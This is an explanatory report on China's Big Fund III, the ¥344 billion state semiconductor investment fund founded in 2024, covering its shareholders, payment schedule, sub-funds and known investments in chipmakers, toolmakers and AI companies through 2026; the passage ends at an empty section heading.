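# Big Fund III: the capital and purpose of China's 2024 semiconductor investment fund

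## What is the Big Fund, and why did China create a third phase?

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually known as the Big Fund, is the Chinese central government's main vehicle for buying shares in semiconductor companies. Its three phases began in 2014, 2019 and 2024. The latest, Big Fund III, is a state company established on 24 May 2024 with a registered capital of ¥344 billion (about US$47.5 billion). Registered capital is the amount a Chinese company's shareholders have committed to contribute, whether or not they have paid it yet. The amount pledged to Big Fund III roughly equals that of the first two phases combined, based on figures in Lim (2024), *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development*.

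### A shareholder with a policy

Chinese officials call funds of this kind government guidance funds. *Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) describes them as public-private vehicles meant both to earn a return and to serve industrial policy. The state gets no money back from a grant, while a loan must be repaid with interest, which a chipmaker with a half-built factory may not manage. A guidance fund buys shares instead, so the company takes on no debt, and the state gains if the shares rise and loses if the company fails.

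An early purchase shows how the fund invests. In February 2015, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, announced that Big Fund I would buy 4.7 billion new shares at HK$0.6593 each, about HK$3.1 billion in all (SMIC, 2015). SMIC could spend the money on new capacity, debt repayment or general purposes. The fund also got the right to nominate one director.

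Such a stake is normally a temporary minority stake. Under a 2007 policy document, guidance funds were to sell their stake in a venture capital firm five years after investing, either to other shareholders or to new investors, according to Caixin's *Four Things to Know About the State’s Role in China’s Private Investment* (2020).

Guidance funds are meant to guide other people's money. A government sponsor typically aims to supply 20 to 30% of a fund and raise the rest from outside investors, whose contributions are called "social capital". To attract them, the sponsor may agree to bear their losses. The results have often been disappointing. Luong and colleagues report that by early 2020 officials had set up 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of ¥11 trillion but had raised ¥4.76 trillion. Many of the "social capital" investors were themselves state-owned companies and state banks.

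The Big Fund is an extreme case of this. Jiang Liang, a Chinese commentator quoted by Luong and colleagues, complained in 2018 that the first phase had attracted no private capital. He was nearly right. SMIC's *发行股份购买资产暨关联交易报告书* (2026), a report to investors on a share deal, lists the shareholders of Big Fund I. The Ministry of Finance holds 36.47%, the investment arm of the state-owned China Development Bank 22.29% and the state tobacco monopoly 11.14%. Private businesses such as Fujian Sanan Group appear only among stakes of 0.10% or less.

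### The chip industry in outline

Engineers design a chip's circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which checks that the circuits will work and turns them into the geometric patterns a factory needs. Many design companies own no factory, so they send their patterns to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. SMIC is a foundry, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company is the industry leader.

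Fabrication is the making of the chip itself on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is 12 inches across in modern plants. A lithography machine uses light to print one layer of the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then etch material away, implant charged atoms or lay down thin films, and the cycle starts again for the next layer. Engineers grade a process by its "node", a figure in nanometres that roughly indicates how fine the features are. A smaller node fits more transistors into the same area. Finally, a packaging plant cuts up the wafer, encloses the chips and tests them.

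All of this depends on the factory's suppliers. Some make the equipment, and others make the materials, including wafers, gases, photoresist (the light-sensitive coating) and other chemicals. A few of these suppliers have no substitute. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light.

Memory chips, which store data, are a separate business from logic chips, which perform calculations. DRAM holds data only while the power is on, while flash keeps it after the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips placed beside an AI processor, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data.

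### What the first two phases bought

In 2013 China imported $232.2 billion worth of chips, more than it spent on foreign oil (China Daily, 2014). The State Council, China's cabinet, responded in June 2014 with guidelines for the industry. In the full text (*国家集成电路产业发展推进纲要*, from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, or MIIT), the cabinet said that chipmakers struggled to raise money and that the country relied heavily on imports. By 2020 it wanted mass production at 16/14 nanometres and industry sales growing by more than 20% a year. It wanted the main parts of the supply chain to reach an advanced international level by 2030.

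One of the remedies was a national investment fund. The guidelines put manufacturing first, and design, packaging, equipment and materials second. China already planned to develop its own lithography machines, etching machines and photoresist eight years before the US controls that now dominate discussion of the Big Fund.

Big Fund I followed on 26 September 2014, and a separate firm, Sino IC Capital, managed its money. The fund invested in 70 projects and 23 publicly known chip companies, according to *复盘国家大基金投资路线*, an analysis by the broker Tianfeng Securities republished by the industry association SEMI. The investments included 32/28-nanometre production lines, 12-inch wafers and takeovers by packaging companies. Another broker, GF Securities, estimated that at least 60% of the capital went into chipmaking, in line with the guidelines.

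Big Fund II shows that a phase's stated purpose is poor evidence of where its money went. The fund was meant to secure the supply chain by investing in core equipment and key components, according to *官宣!国家大基金三期成立,AI相关芯片或成为新的投资重点* (2024), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网). Yet the broker CSC Financial estimated that 75% of the money went into wafer fabrication. In 2023 the fund put ¥14.56 billion into a single memory-chip company, Changxin Xinqiao, for about a third of its registered capital. Part of the reason may be that a factory can use billions of dollars and a young toolmaker only a fraction of that, so shares of money understate how many equipment companies a fund has backed.

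环球网 also credits the first phase with drawing in more than ¥500 billion of other capital, and the second with nearly ¥600 billion. These figures deserve some caution, since the first figure includes money from local government funds and it is hard to tell how much of that money would have gone into chips anyway.

### The record

SMIC is the most cited success. It made the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's Mate 60 phones, released in August 2023. Lim recounts that this surprised the Biden administration, whose officials had expected export controls to prevent such a chip. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) became China's largest maker of memory chips and was on course to challenge Micron of the United States and SK Hynix of South Korea until Washington put it on a trade blacklist in December 2022.

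It is unclear how much of this the fund caused, since SMIC was already fourteen years old when Big Fund I began. *国家产业投资基金与企业创新* (Zhang and Zheng, 2021) is probably the best attempt by Chinese economists to answer that question. It uses data on listed Chinese companies from 2009 to 2019 to compare how companies exposed to the fund changed after 2014 with how other companies changed over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends common to both groups. The paper found that the fund significantly raised companies' innovation inputs and had a clear effect on their innovation output. The effect was concentrated in large companies, in capital- and technology-intensive industries, and in cities with a well-educated workforce. The main weakness of any such comparison is selection, because if the fund's managers picked companies that were about to speed up anyway,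 the method attributes that to the fund.

China's chip sales grew by 20.3% a year between 2012 and 2018, almost three times the world rate, according to the Tianfeng analysis that SEMI published. But the country's more than 500 design companies together earned only 60 to 70% as much as the American firm Qualcomm, and the whole industry spent less on research than Intel alone.

The prominent failure is Tsinghua Unigroup, the state-linked parent of the phone-chip designer Unisoc. It borrowed heavily to enter the industry through acquisitions, defaulted on its bonds and went through a bankruptcy reorganisation. The Big Fund had invested in the group, and TechNode's *State-backed big funds manage 60% of China’s VC, PE money* (2020) cited Chinese media reports from May 2020 that Unisoc had raised ¥5 billion from the fund. The failure reflects a limit of the guidance-fund model as much as an error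 of judgement, because a minority shareholder can do little about a parent company's debts.

The Big Fund should not be blamed for the collapse of Wuhan Hongxin, a foundry meant to rival Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company that shut down in June 2021 without having sold a chip. Lim makes clear that its government backer was the city of Wuhan.

Big Fund I has done well financially, at least on paper. Unaudited accounts in SMIC's deal report show net profits of ¥18.3 billion in 2023 and ¥26.6 billion in 2024. Much of that profit probably comes from the rising value of shares the fund still holds, because its operations consumed cash in 2024. But the fund has begun to get its money out. Its investment activities brought in a net ¥16.4 billion in 2024, and in December 2025 it cut its registered capital by ¥18 billion, which is the usual way for a company to return capital to its owners.

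### The 2022 investigations

In July 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency began investigating the people who ran the fund. Within a month it had confirmed that it was investigating six or more people who held, or had once held, senior posts at the fund or at Sino IC Capital, which managed its money, according to Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China’s Scandal-Struck Chip Industry ‘Big Fund’* (2022). They included Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, and Lu Jun, who had headed Sino IC Capital from 2014 to 2020. In September the authorities detained Ren Kai, a vice president of Sino IC Capital, according to Caixin's *Another ‘Big Fund’ Honcho Under Corruption Probe* (2022). They also investigated Xiao Yaqing, the head of MIIT. In March 2024 prosecutors charged Lu with bribery.

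Luong and colleagues had written that guidance funds were meant, among other things, to use professional managers and the profit motive to reduce the corruption that comes with subsidies. But one firm managed the Big Fund's whole portfolio, and almost all the shareholders who might have disciplined it were arms of the state.

The fund made no new investments for some months. It resumed investing in early 2023 and chose Zhang Xin as its new head on 10 March.

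### Why a third phase

China created a third phase partly because a new one was due. Each phase is a pool of money that its managers invest over several years, and they then hold those investments and gradually sell them. Big Fund I had finished investing by May 2018, Big Fund II started in 2019, and Big Fund III followed five years later, in 2024. A third phase of some kind would probably have come even without pressure from Washington.

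In October 2022, while the fund was dormant, the US government restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them. This changed the fund's task. Until then, Chinese foundries lacked capital, and with enough of it they could buy most of their machines from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. Afterwards, a factory making advanced chips could have the money and still be unable to buy the machines. Solving that problem requires producing the missing tools and materials in China, not just financing more plants. *How to Better Mobilize Private Investment in the Chip Sector* (2024), an opinion article in Caixin, describes the third phase's mission as distinct from those of the earlier phases and cites foreign restrictions and dependence on foreign technology as the reasons.

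The controls also created customers for Chinese suppliers. Linghao Bao, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, told Lim that they make Chinese companies "more willing to seek domestic alternatives". A foundry that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to try an unproven Chinese one, and Chinese toolmakers cannot improve without orders. Bao also saw the size of Big Fund III as a sign that Beijing had grown more confident of progress. This is less persuasive, because a government alarmed at losing its suppliers might have raised just as much.

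### Three companies with one nickname

Big Fund I, II and III are separate companies, each with its own shareholders and holdings. They are easy to confuse because the press often calls any of them "the Big Fund", and because Zhang Xin is the legal representative of both the first and the third.

The fund's phases are easy to confuse. After a deal in June 2026, Cao (2026) reported in *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record Star Market buyout* that the state-backed "Big Fund" had become SMIC's third-largest shareholder, but did not specify a phase. A reader could wrongly assume that some of the ¥344 billion raised for Big Fund III two years earlier had gone into SMIC. The new shareholder was Big Fund I, which SMIC (2026) identified in its notice to shareholders as a company founded on 26 September 2014, with a term that runs to September 2029 and the Ministry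 of Finance as its largest owner at 36.47%.

The fund also put in no new money. It already owned 32% of a SMIC subsidiary that runs a 12-inch foundry business in Beijing. SMIC wanted full ownership, so it issued new shares to the fund and four other investors in exchange for their combined 49%. The fund received 357 million shares worth ¥26.5 billion, in a deal that valued the subsidiary at almost twice its book value. The deal mostly turned the fund's old stake in an unlisted company into shares it can sell after twelve months, though Cao saw it as a sign that Beijing still relies on the Big Fund's "financial muscle" to finance expansion.

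SMIC's *关于发行股份购买资产暨关联交易之发行结果暨股本变动的公告* (2026) lists Big Fund I as the company's third-largest shareholder, with 4.17%, behind the nominee company that holds shares for investors in Hong Kong and an arm of the state-owned Datang group. Including shares held through a Hong Kong subsidiary, Big Fund I has 6.80%. The subsidiary reduced its holding from 383 million SMIC shares in November 2025 to 225 million in June 2026. Big Fund II is listed separately with 1.49%, and Big Fund III is not among the ten largest shareholders.

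## Who put up the ¥344 billion, and how much of it has been paid?

Big Fund III has 19 shareholders, and the largest all belong to the Chinese state. They signed a promoters' agreement, the contract in which a company's founders commit to buying its first shares. Most of the percentages below come from TechNode. The banks' figures come from 鄒's 2024 report for the news agency Cailian Press, *商业银行首度亮相!六大行出资1140亿元入股大基金三期*. The amounts for China Development Bank Capital and Shanghai Guosheng are their percentages multiplied by ¥344 billion.

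| Shareholder | Stake | Amount pledged (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Finance | 17.44% | 60.0 |
| China Development Bank Capital | 10.47% | 36.0 |
| Shanghai Guosheng Group | 8.72% | 30.0 |
| Industrial and Commercial Bank of China | 6.25% | 21.5 |
| Agricultural Bank of China | 6.25% | 21.5 |
| Bank of China | 6.25% | 21.5 |
| China Construction Bank | 6.25% | 21.5 |
| Bank of Communications | 5.81% | 20.0 |
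| Postal Savings Bank of China | 2.33% | 8.0 |
| Ten other shareholders together | 30.23% | 104.0 |
| Total | 100% | 344.0 |

The other ten shareholders have pledged an average of ¥10.4 billion each. 鄒 ranks the four big banks as joint fourth-largest shareholders, so none of these ten has pledged more than ¥21.5 billion. The fund's investors include several funds backed by local governments, according to Bloomberg's *China’s $50 Billion Chip Fund Switches Tack to Fight US Curbs* (2025).

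The Ministry of Finance has a smaller share of Big Fund III than of Big Fund I, where it holds 36.47%, but it pledged more money, at ¥60 billion against about ¥36 billion in 2014. China Development Bank Capital's share has roughly halved, although its pledge rose from about ¥22 billion to ¥36 billion. Both shares fell because the six commercial banks together pledged ¥114 billion, or 33.14% of the total. That amount exceeds the entire registered capital of Big Fund I.

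Big Fund III is still largely a state venture. The ministry, the six banks and China Development Bank's investment arm account for 61% of the capital. As in many other guidance funds, much of the "social capital" comes from state-owned companies.

### Why the commercial banks joined

The China Development Bank is a policy bank, which exists to finance the state's projects. Commercial banks take deposits from the public and mostly make loans, so owning shares in young chip companies through a fund is very different from their usual business. According to 鄒, no commercial bank had invested in the first two phases.

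One explanation is a change in banking rules. A bank must fund part of its assets with its shareholders' money, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors do. Regulators make this requirement stricter for risky assets by multiplying the value of each asset by a "risk weight". In November 2023 China's banking regulator published rules, effective from 1 January 2024, that cut the weight from 400% to 250% for stakes that a bank holds for policy reasons and with special approval from the State Council. People in the industry told 鄒 that the Big Fund should qualify.

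The new weight substantially reduces the capital a bank must hold against its stake. A fully paid ¥21.5 billion stake counts as ¥86 billion of assets at the old weight and about ¥54 billion at the new one. If a bank needs capital equal to 10% of its weighted assets, a round number chosen for illustration, it must hold ¥8.6 billion against the stake under the old rule and ¥5.4 billion under the new one. For all six banks together, the requirement falls by about ¥17 billion.

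Although the investment had become cheaper, a weight of 250% is still high, since an ordinary company loan typically carries about 100%. The banks probably joined mainly because the government wanted them to. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China's *Announcement on External Investment* (2024) called the purchase a strategic decision made "in light of the major decision of the nation" on integrated circuits, and gave no forecast of the return. Agricultural Bank of China gave the same reasons in almost identical language in its own filing that day. Both boards had approved the investment on 30 November 2023 with no dissenting votes. Six banks that had each judged the investment on its merits would be unlikely to produce such similar documents.

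The banks may still get some business from the fund. Zeng Shengjun, a researcher at an institute belonging to Bank of China, said the banks could lend to chip projects and help the fund assess risks (Liu and Ma, 2024, *Six banks to invest in big way in IC fund*). Zeng's view is not independent, because Bank of China is one of the investors. A bank that lends to a company in the fund's portfolio could also lose money on both the loan and its investment in the fund if that company fails.

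### Ten years to pay

The ¥344 billion is the fund's registered capital, and the shareholders did not hand it all over in May 2024. The part they have paid is called paid-in capital, and it can remain much smaller for years.

According to the bank filings, ICBC agreed to pay its ¥21.5 billion in full within ten years of the fund's registration, or by May 2034, and Agricultural Bank of China accepted the same terms. 鄒 reports that the other four banks also announced a ten-year period. Both ICBC and Agricultural Bank warned that the schedule needed the consent of the relevant authorities because a revised Company Law would take effect on 1 July 2024.

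Before the revision, founders could promise large sums and take decades to pay them. Shareholders in a limited liability company, the usual form for a small business, now have five years to pay. The founders of a joint-stock company, whose capital is divided into shares, must pay for all their shares before the company is established, according to China Justice Observer, a legal information site. Big Fund III is a joint-stock company, so if its founders had registered it in July instead of May, they would have had to pay the whole ¥344 billion first.

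The State Council set the terms of a transition period for existing companies in regulations signed by Premier Li Qiang, according to Xinhua's *China issues regulations on implementing registered capital management system of Company Law* (2024). The five-year limit, often the only one mentioned in brief accounts of the regulations, applies to limited liability companies. The founders of an existing joint-stock company must pay in full by 30 June 2027, according to the law firm CMS's *3 years transition period for adjustment of capital contribution of existing companies*.

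An exception lets companies whose operations involve state interests or major public interests keep their original schedule if the authorities agree. Another law firm, Chang Tsi & Partners, says the State Council's market supervision department makes that decision. Big Fund III looks like an obvious candidate, given its purpose and that the Ministry of Finance is its largest shareholder. Even so, the banks listed the need for consent as a risk of the investment.

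How long the shareholders have to pay strongly affects how quickly the fund can spend. Spread evenly over ten years, ¥344 billion comes to ¥34.4 billion a year, or about US$4.8 billion, of which ICBC would pay ¥2.15 billion. If the exception did not apply, the shareholders would have had about three years to pay, and the average would be roughly ¥111 billion a year.

Neither average is a forecast, because the ten-year term is a deadline and the banks did not announce annual instalments. Investment funds commonly ask their investors for money when they have something to buy, since idle cash earns little. Big Fund III could therefore collect much more than ¥34.4 billion in a year when it invests heavily, and very little when it makes few investments.

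### How much has arrived

The Ministry of Finance, the largest shareholder, pledged ¥60 billion, which is 17.44% of the ¥344 billion and exactly matches its stake. Some early news reports gave the impression that it had already paid. A Reuters report in Daily Sabah, citing the company database Tianyancha, said the ministry had a 17% stake and "paid-in capital of 60 billion yuan". The ministry may have paid some of the money at once, but that figure is the full pledge and is not evidence of any payment.

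The best evidence on payment is a June 2025 Bloomberg report. People familiar with the matter said the fund had so far secured only a portion of the ¥344 billion because Beijing was being more careful with its semiconductor investments. They expected the shortfall to be temporary but did not give an amount. Neither the ministry nor the fund answered Bloomberg's questions.

"Secured" is ambiguous, but the shareholders had agreed a year earlier to subscribe for the full amount, so the sources presumably meant that much of the cash had not arrived. That by itself is unremarkable, because shareholders paying at an even rate over ten years would have paid only about ¥37 billion after 13 months. The reported explanation is more worrying for the fund. If the government was holding money back out of caution, the fund's size depends on Beijing's continued approval of its plans as well as on the payment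 schedule. Bloomberg also wrote of what would happen "if" the fund reached its original scale, which suggests that its reporters did not assume it would receive the full amount.

Later transactions show that the fund is active but not how much cash it has received. DQ India's *China's Big Fund Phase III invests in lithographic material related company* reports that one sub-fund, a partnership through which Big Fund III invests, was formed on 31 December 2024 with a stated capital of ¥71.07 billion. If payments to Big Fund III were spread evenly over time, it would have received only about ¥21 billion by that date, so the sub-fund's capital is probably also a pledge, to be paid over several years. Adding it to the ¥344 billion would count the same money twice, because Big Fund III is the sub-fund's main investor.

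In December 2025 SMIC announced that Big Fund III and the same six state banks would take part in a capital increase totalling US$7.778 billion, according to the market research firm TrendForce. That total covers several investors, so it can't be used to estimate Big Fund III's own cash.

From this evidence, we can conclude only that the shareholders have paid part of the ¥344 billion and still owe the rest. Equal payments over ten years would total about ¥87 billion by December 2026, but the true figure could be well above or below that.

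### How the three phases compare

Big Fund III is the largest of the three phases, though news reports disagree about the size of the first. Zhang (2024), in *China Sets Up Largest of Three Chip-Focused Big Funds With USD47.5 Billion*, gives ¥98.7 billion for Big Fund I. Liu and Ma and the Reuters report in Daily Sabah both give ¥138.7 billion, which they describe as registered capital.

Both numbers are real, but only the smaller one is registered capital, which 鄒, using Tianyancha's data, puts at ¥98.72 billion. The larger one is the total that Big Fund I raised, as 环球网 correctly describes it, and is about ¥40 billion more than the registered capital. Big Fund I cut its registered capital by ¥18 billion in December 2025, to about ¥81 billion, which may add to the confusion.

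| Phase | Year founded | Registered capital at the outset (¥ billion) | Total commonly given for funds raised (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund I | 2014 | 98.7 | 138.7 |
| Big Fund II | 2019 | 204.2 | 204.2 |
| Big Fund III | 2024 | 344.0 | 344.0 (pledged) |

*注册资本3440亿元!国家大基金三期来了,目标对准“卡脖子”环节* (倪, 2024) compares the funds by registered capital. On that measure, the first two phases total ¥302.9 billion, and Big Fund III is about 14% larger. By money raised, the first two total ¥342.9 billion, and Big Fund III exceeds them by only ¥1.1 billion. Both comparisons set capital pledged in 2024 against totals that include money Big Fund I had finished investing six years earlier.

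The fund's planned size seems to have changed before the launch. Reuters reported in September 2023 that a third phase was coming, with a target of about US$40 billion. Press reports in early 2024 gave a figure of more than US$27 billion, and the fund registered with US$47.5 billion in May 2024. The figures may differ because some reports counted only the money officials had lined up so far, while others gave the total they hoped to raise. The bank boards had approved their investments by the end of November 2023, between the first two reports, so at least part of the capital was in place on paper while the press was still discussing the target.

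Expectations for the fund continued to change after it was registered. An earlier Bloomberg headline reported an adviser's prediction that the fund would exceed its US$47.5 billion goal, but by June 2025 Bloomberg's sources were explaining why it had not yet reached that amount.

### The comparison with the US CHIPS Act

Commentators often compare Big Fund III with the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 US law that subsidises domestic chip production. The act provides US$39 billion in grants for chipmakers and US$75 billion in loans and loan guarantees, according to Bloomberg figures that 倪 cites. Big Fund III's US$47.5 billion is more than the grants but less than the loans and guarantees, so which country looks more generous depends on which figure is used.

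More fundamentally, these are different kinds of money. A company that receives a US$1 billion grant gives up no shares. If the Big Fund instead buys US$1 billion of new shares, the company has the same amount to spend, but its existing owners hold a smaller part of the business. A loan guarantee costs the government money only if the borrower defaults. Adding US$39 billion to US$75 billion therefore gives a total with no clear meaning, and comparing that total with a fund's registered capital is even less meaningful.

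Neither figure includes all of its government's support for the industry. China also offers grants, tax relief and cheap loans, according to a Wall Street Journal article that 倪 cites, and its local governments have their own chip funds. The American figure of US$39 billion leaves out the act's tax credit for companies that build chip factories. A fair comparison would have to estimate how much each kind of support is worth to the companies that receive it, in both countries and over the same years.

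The US$47.5 billion figure converts yuan at the market exchange rate. If construction workers and engineers cost less in China than in the United States, Big Fund III's money buys more of their work than that figure suggests. This advantage largely disappears when a Chinese factory imports a machine, because the foreign supplier charges an international price.

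## What is the money for, and what has it bought?

The founders of Big Fund III have published little about what the money is for. The clearest statement comes from Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, which told investors in a May 2024 filing that the fund aims to "guide social capital" into the chip industry and to invest across "the full industrial chain". The statement is reliable because the bank signed the founding agreement and made the filing under stock exchange rules, but the wording is broad enough for any kind of chip company to qualify.

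A more recent description is at least as broad. In a December 2025 filing, SMIC wrote that Big Fund III invests mainly in chip production, chip design, packaging and testing, and equipment and materials. SMIC described Big Fund I and Big Fund II in almost the same words, so the three phases have the same stated purpose.

The filing shows that Sino IC Capital manages the first two phases, while Big Fund III manages itself. The corruption investigations of 2022 are a likely reason for the change, though SMIC doesn't give one. The funds' management is not fully separate, because Huang Dengshan, one of SMIC's directors, is a vice president of all three.

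### Where the specific claims came from

The idea that Big Fund III would concentrate on equipment goes back to a September 2023 Reuters report that relied on unnamed sources. The fund was then only a plan, and the company was not created until eight months later. When the fund registered, Asia Business Daily's *China Establishes 'Largest Ever' Semiconductor Fund... Countering US Pressure* noted that the target sectors had not been disclosed, and mentioned equipment and materials only as what "the market expects". Within months, Shilov's *China starts Big Fund III spending* stated as fact that the fund is "primarily meant to support" makers of chip production equipment, without citing a source.

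The expectation that the fund will support HBM and AI chips comes from the broker Huaxin Securities, whose view 环球网 reported at the launch. Huaxin argued that the first two phases had invested mainly in equipment and materials, and that AI was now making processors and memory more important, so the third phase would probably keep supporting equipment and materials and add HBM. This is weak evidence, because it is a forecast from general trends and its premise about the earlier phases looks wrong. Most of that money seems to have gone into chipmaking. Asia Business Daily reported that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei also predicted a focus on AI products, because US controls had made them hard to import.

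In June 2025, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the fund would support companies in areas that were holding China back, such as lithography and electronic design automation (EDA) software, a field that the American companies Cadence and Synopsys dominate. They also said that the fund had instructions to encourage consolidation, that it would hold its investments for longer than the earlier phases had, and that its first major investments were months away.

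Bloomberg's is the best of the unofficial accounts. Its sources seem to have had inside knowledge, and they made testable claims, including a prediction about timing that came true that September. But they were describing intentions, and Bloomberg said it was unclear whether the managers had identified any targets.

### Three layers of money

Big Fund III makes most of its investments through sub-funds, so it is easy to count the same money more than once. Suppose shareholders pay ¥100 into Big Fund III, the fund pays it into a sub-fund, and the sub-fund buys ¥100 of new shares in a toolmaker. Adding up the capital at each layer gives ¥300, but the toolmaker receives only ¥100.

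The largest sub-fund is Huaxin Dingxin (a different business from Huaxin Securities), with about ¥93 billion. The next is Guotou Jixin, whose capital DQ India gave as ¥71.07 billion. Together they have about ¥164 billion. Li's *China's Big Fund Phase 3* reported a similar figure, ¥160 billion, for the launch. Shilov, citing Nikkei, gave only ¥93 billion, probably counting Huaxin Dingxin alone.

Bloomberg's sources mentioned three sub-funds without naming them. The third is almost certainly the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which received approval on 17 January 2025 with registered capital of ¥60.06 billion, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. Big Fund III pledged ¥60 billion of this, or 99.9%, as the only limited partner (an investor that supplies money but does not run the partnership). That figure comes from *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a comparison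 of three state funds by the Chinese investment commentary account 战投观察. The other partner is a management firm under a Shanghai state asset manager. The AI fund has a 13-year term and may invest only in AI.

The three sub-funds have a combined capital of about ¥224 billion. If nearly all of it comes from Big Fund III, they account for about 65% of the fund's ¥344 billion and leave roughly ¥120 billion for direct purchases and other uses. These figures are all pledges and don't show how much any chip company has received.

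According to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), which draws on the Chinese trade publication ijiwei, the sub-fund Huaxin Dingxin covers advanced packaging and the integration of IP (circuit designs that companies license to one another). Guotou Jixin covers equipment and materials, and an AI arm covers computing chips. Shilov had written that the ¥93 billion was for equipment and materials. If TrendForce is right, the sub-fund for equipment is the smaller one, with ¥71 billion.

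### The known deals

The table lists the main investments that were public by early December 2026. Dollar amounts are converted at ¥7 to the dollar, and a dash means the figure is not available.

| Date | Company | Investor | Stake | Sum (¥ billion) | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Tuojing Jianke (Piotech subsidiary) | Guotou Jixin | – | 0.45 | Chip-bonding machines |
| December 2025 | SMIC South | Big Fund III directly | 8.361% | 12.8 | Advanced foundry |
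| June 2026 | AMEC | Guotou Jixin | 53.33% of a share sale | 0.8 | Chipmaking machines |
| July 2026 | Shenyang Zhengxin (owner of Compart) | Guotou Jixin | – | – | Gas-flow parts |
| By August 2026 | Tiansui Xinyuan | Huaxin Dingxin | 31.58% | 0.3 | Image-processing IP |
| By August 2026 | Anhui Juhe | Huaxin Dingxin | 18% | – | Advanced packaging |
| October 2026 | Hua Hong's third Wuxi company | Huaxin Dingxin | 15% | about 4.4 | Speciality foundry |
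| By October 2026 | About 16 AI companies | National AI fund | Mostly small | about 5.4 | AI models, robots, security |

Big Fund III's largest purchase by far is a stake in a chip factory. On 29 December 2025 it agreed to pay US$1.832 billion for 8.361% of SMIC South, a SMIC subsidiary. When the fund's second phase invested in SMIC South, 格隆匯's *中芯國際(00981.HK):中芯南方獲國家集成電路基金II等注資65億美元 加快先進製程產能擴充* (2020) described the company's task as expanding advanced production. The 2025 deal raised US$7.778 billion from five investors. SMIC's list of investors includes no banks, so the six state banks that early coverage counted among them take part only as shareholders of Big Fund III.

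SMIC said the money was meant to reduce SMIC South's debt relative to its assets. Big Fund III had to pay 40% of its share, about US$733 million, by 31 December 2025, two days after signing, and owes the rest by the end of 2026. The first payment is one of the few firm signs of how much cash the fund could raise at short notice. Big Fund III may nominate a supervisor but no director, whereas Big Fund I and Big Fund II each nominate one of the seven directors. Together, the three funds will own about 33% of SMIC South, and SMIC will own 41.6%.

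The other foundry deal is for less advanced chips. According to 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026), Huaxin Dingxin took 15% of a company that the foundry group Hua Hong had set up in Wuxi a year earlier. The company's registered capital rose from US$6.68 million to US$4.17 billion, so 15% is about US$626 million. The same newspaper's headlines describe a plant for 55,000 12-inch wafers a month, using speciality processes. Such processes are for products such as power chips, which do not need the smallest features. Two months earlier, TrendForce had reported that the third phase was no longer funding mature factories.

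### Tools, parts and packaging

Guotou Jixin's first known deal was in equipment. In September 2025 Piotech, which makes machines that lay down thin films, announced that its subsidiary Tuojing Jianke would raise about ¥1 billion. TrendForce put Guotou Jixin's share at ¥450 million. Trivium China's *The Big Fund III to make first investment in toolmaker* (2025) called this the fund's first investment. The subsidiary makes machines for hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two chips directly, without solder, so chips can sit closer together in a stack such as HBM.

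The AMEC deal at least partly funded a merger. AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of etching machines, sold ¥1.5 billion of new shares alongside its purchase of Hangzhou Zhonggui, which makes machines for polishing wafers. Guotou Jixin bought 53.33% of the new shares for ¥800 million, and Shanghai state investors bought 40%, according to TMTPost's *中微公司:配募获大基金三期支持,战略收购杭州众硅圆满收官* (2026). The fund's stake in AMEC as a whole is far smaller.

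The July 2026 deal gave Guotou Jixin an indirect stake in a foreign supplier through several holding companies. Guotou Jixin became a shareholder of Shenyang Zhengxin, as 券商中国's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026) reported. Fortune Precision, a Chinese maker of parts for chip equipment, and other investors had put ¥2.17 billion into Shenyang Zhengxin in 2025. Shenyang Zhengxin's subsidiary used that money and a ¥1 billion bank loan to buy control of Compart, a Singapore company whose parts carry gases inside chipmaking machines. Compart has more than 70% of the world market for one such part. The purchase put Compart under Chinese ownership, so Chinese toolmakers may not have to replace it as a supplier.

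The amount Guotou Jixin paid is unknown. Shenyang Zhengxin's registered capital rose to about ¥11 million, a tiny fraction of the money that had passed through it. The new shareholders may also be investors who had already paid in 2025, in which case the July entry would record an earlier transaction.

Huaxin Dingxin had invested more slowly, and TrendForce listed only two investments by August 2026. One, Tiansui Xinyuan, received ¥300 million and owns image-processing designs for cars. The other, Anhui Juhe, works on packaging for chiplets, small chips combined in one package to do the work of a larger one.

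### The AI companies

The National AI fund has bought into companies that make no chips. 战投观察 compiled about 16 deals from company records and press reports, totaling about ¥5.4 billion in disclosed investments. The deals include investments in the model developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, Kuaishou's video generator Kling, the speech and language company iFlytek, and two robot makers.

Company records showed that the AI fund held about 0.28% of DeepSeek in July 2026, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). 战投观察 puts the price at about ¥980 million, which would value the company at about ¥350 billion. The stake may have changed since then, because DeepSeek raised money again in November, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported. Such a small holding gives the state little formal power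 over DeepSeek and probably matters more as a sign of official approval.

The fund invested ¥1.4 billion in Kling for a stake of about 1.14%. It also led a Moonshot round of more than US$3.5 billion, but the size of the round is a poor guide to how much the fund itself contributed.

TrendForce also reports that Big Fund III's AI arm invested in three chip designers: YunSilicon, which makes networking chips; TsingMicro, whose chips process data inside the memory; and a Beijing developer of AI accelerators. It gives no amounts. Some or all of these deals may already be among the 16.

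### Stakes that belong to the earlier phases

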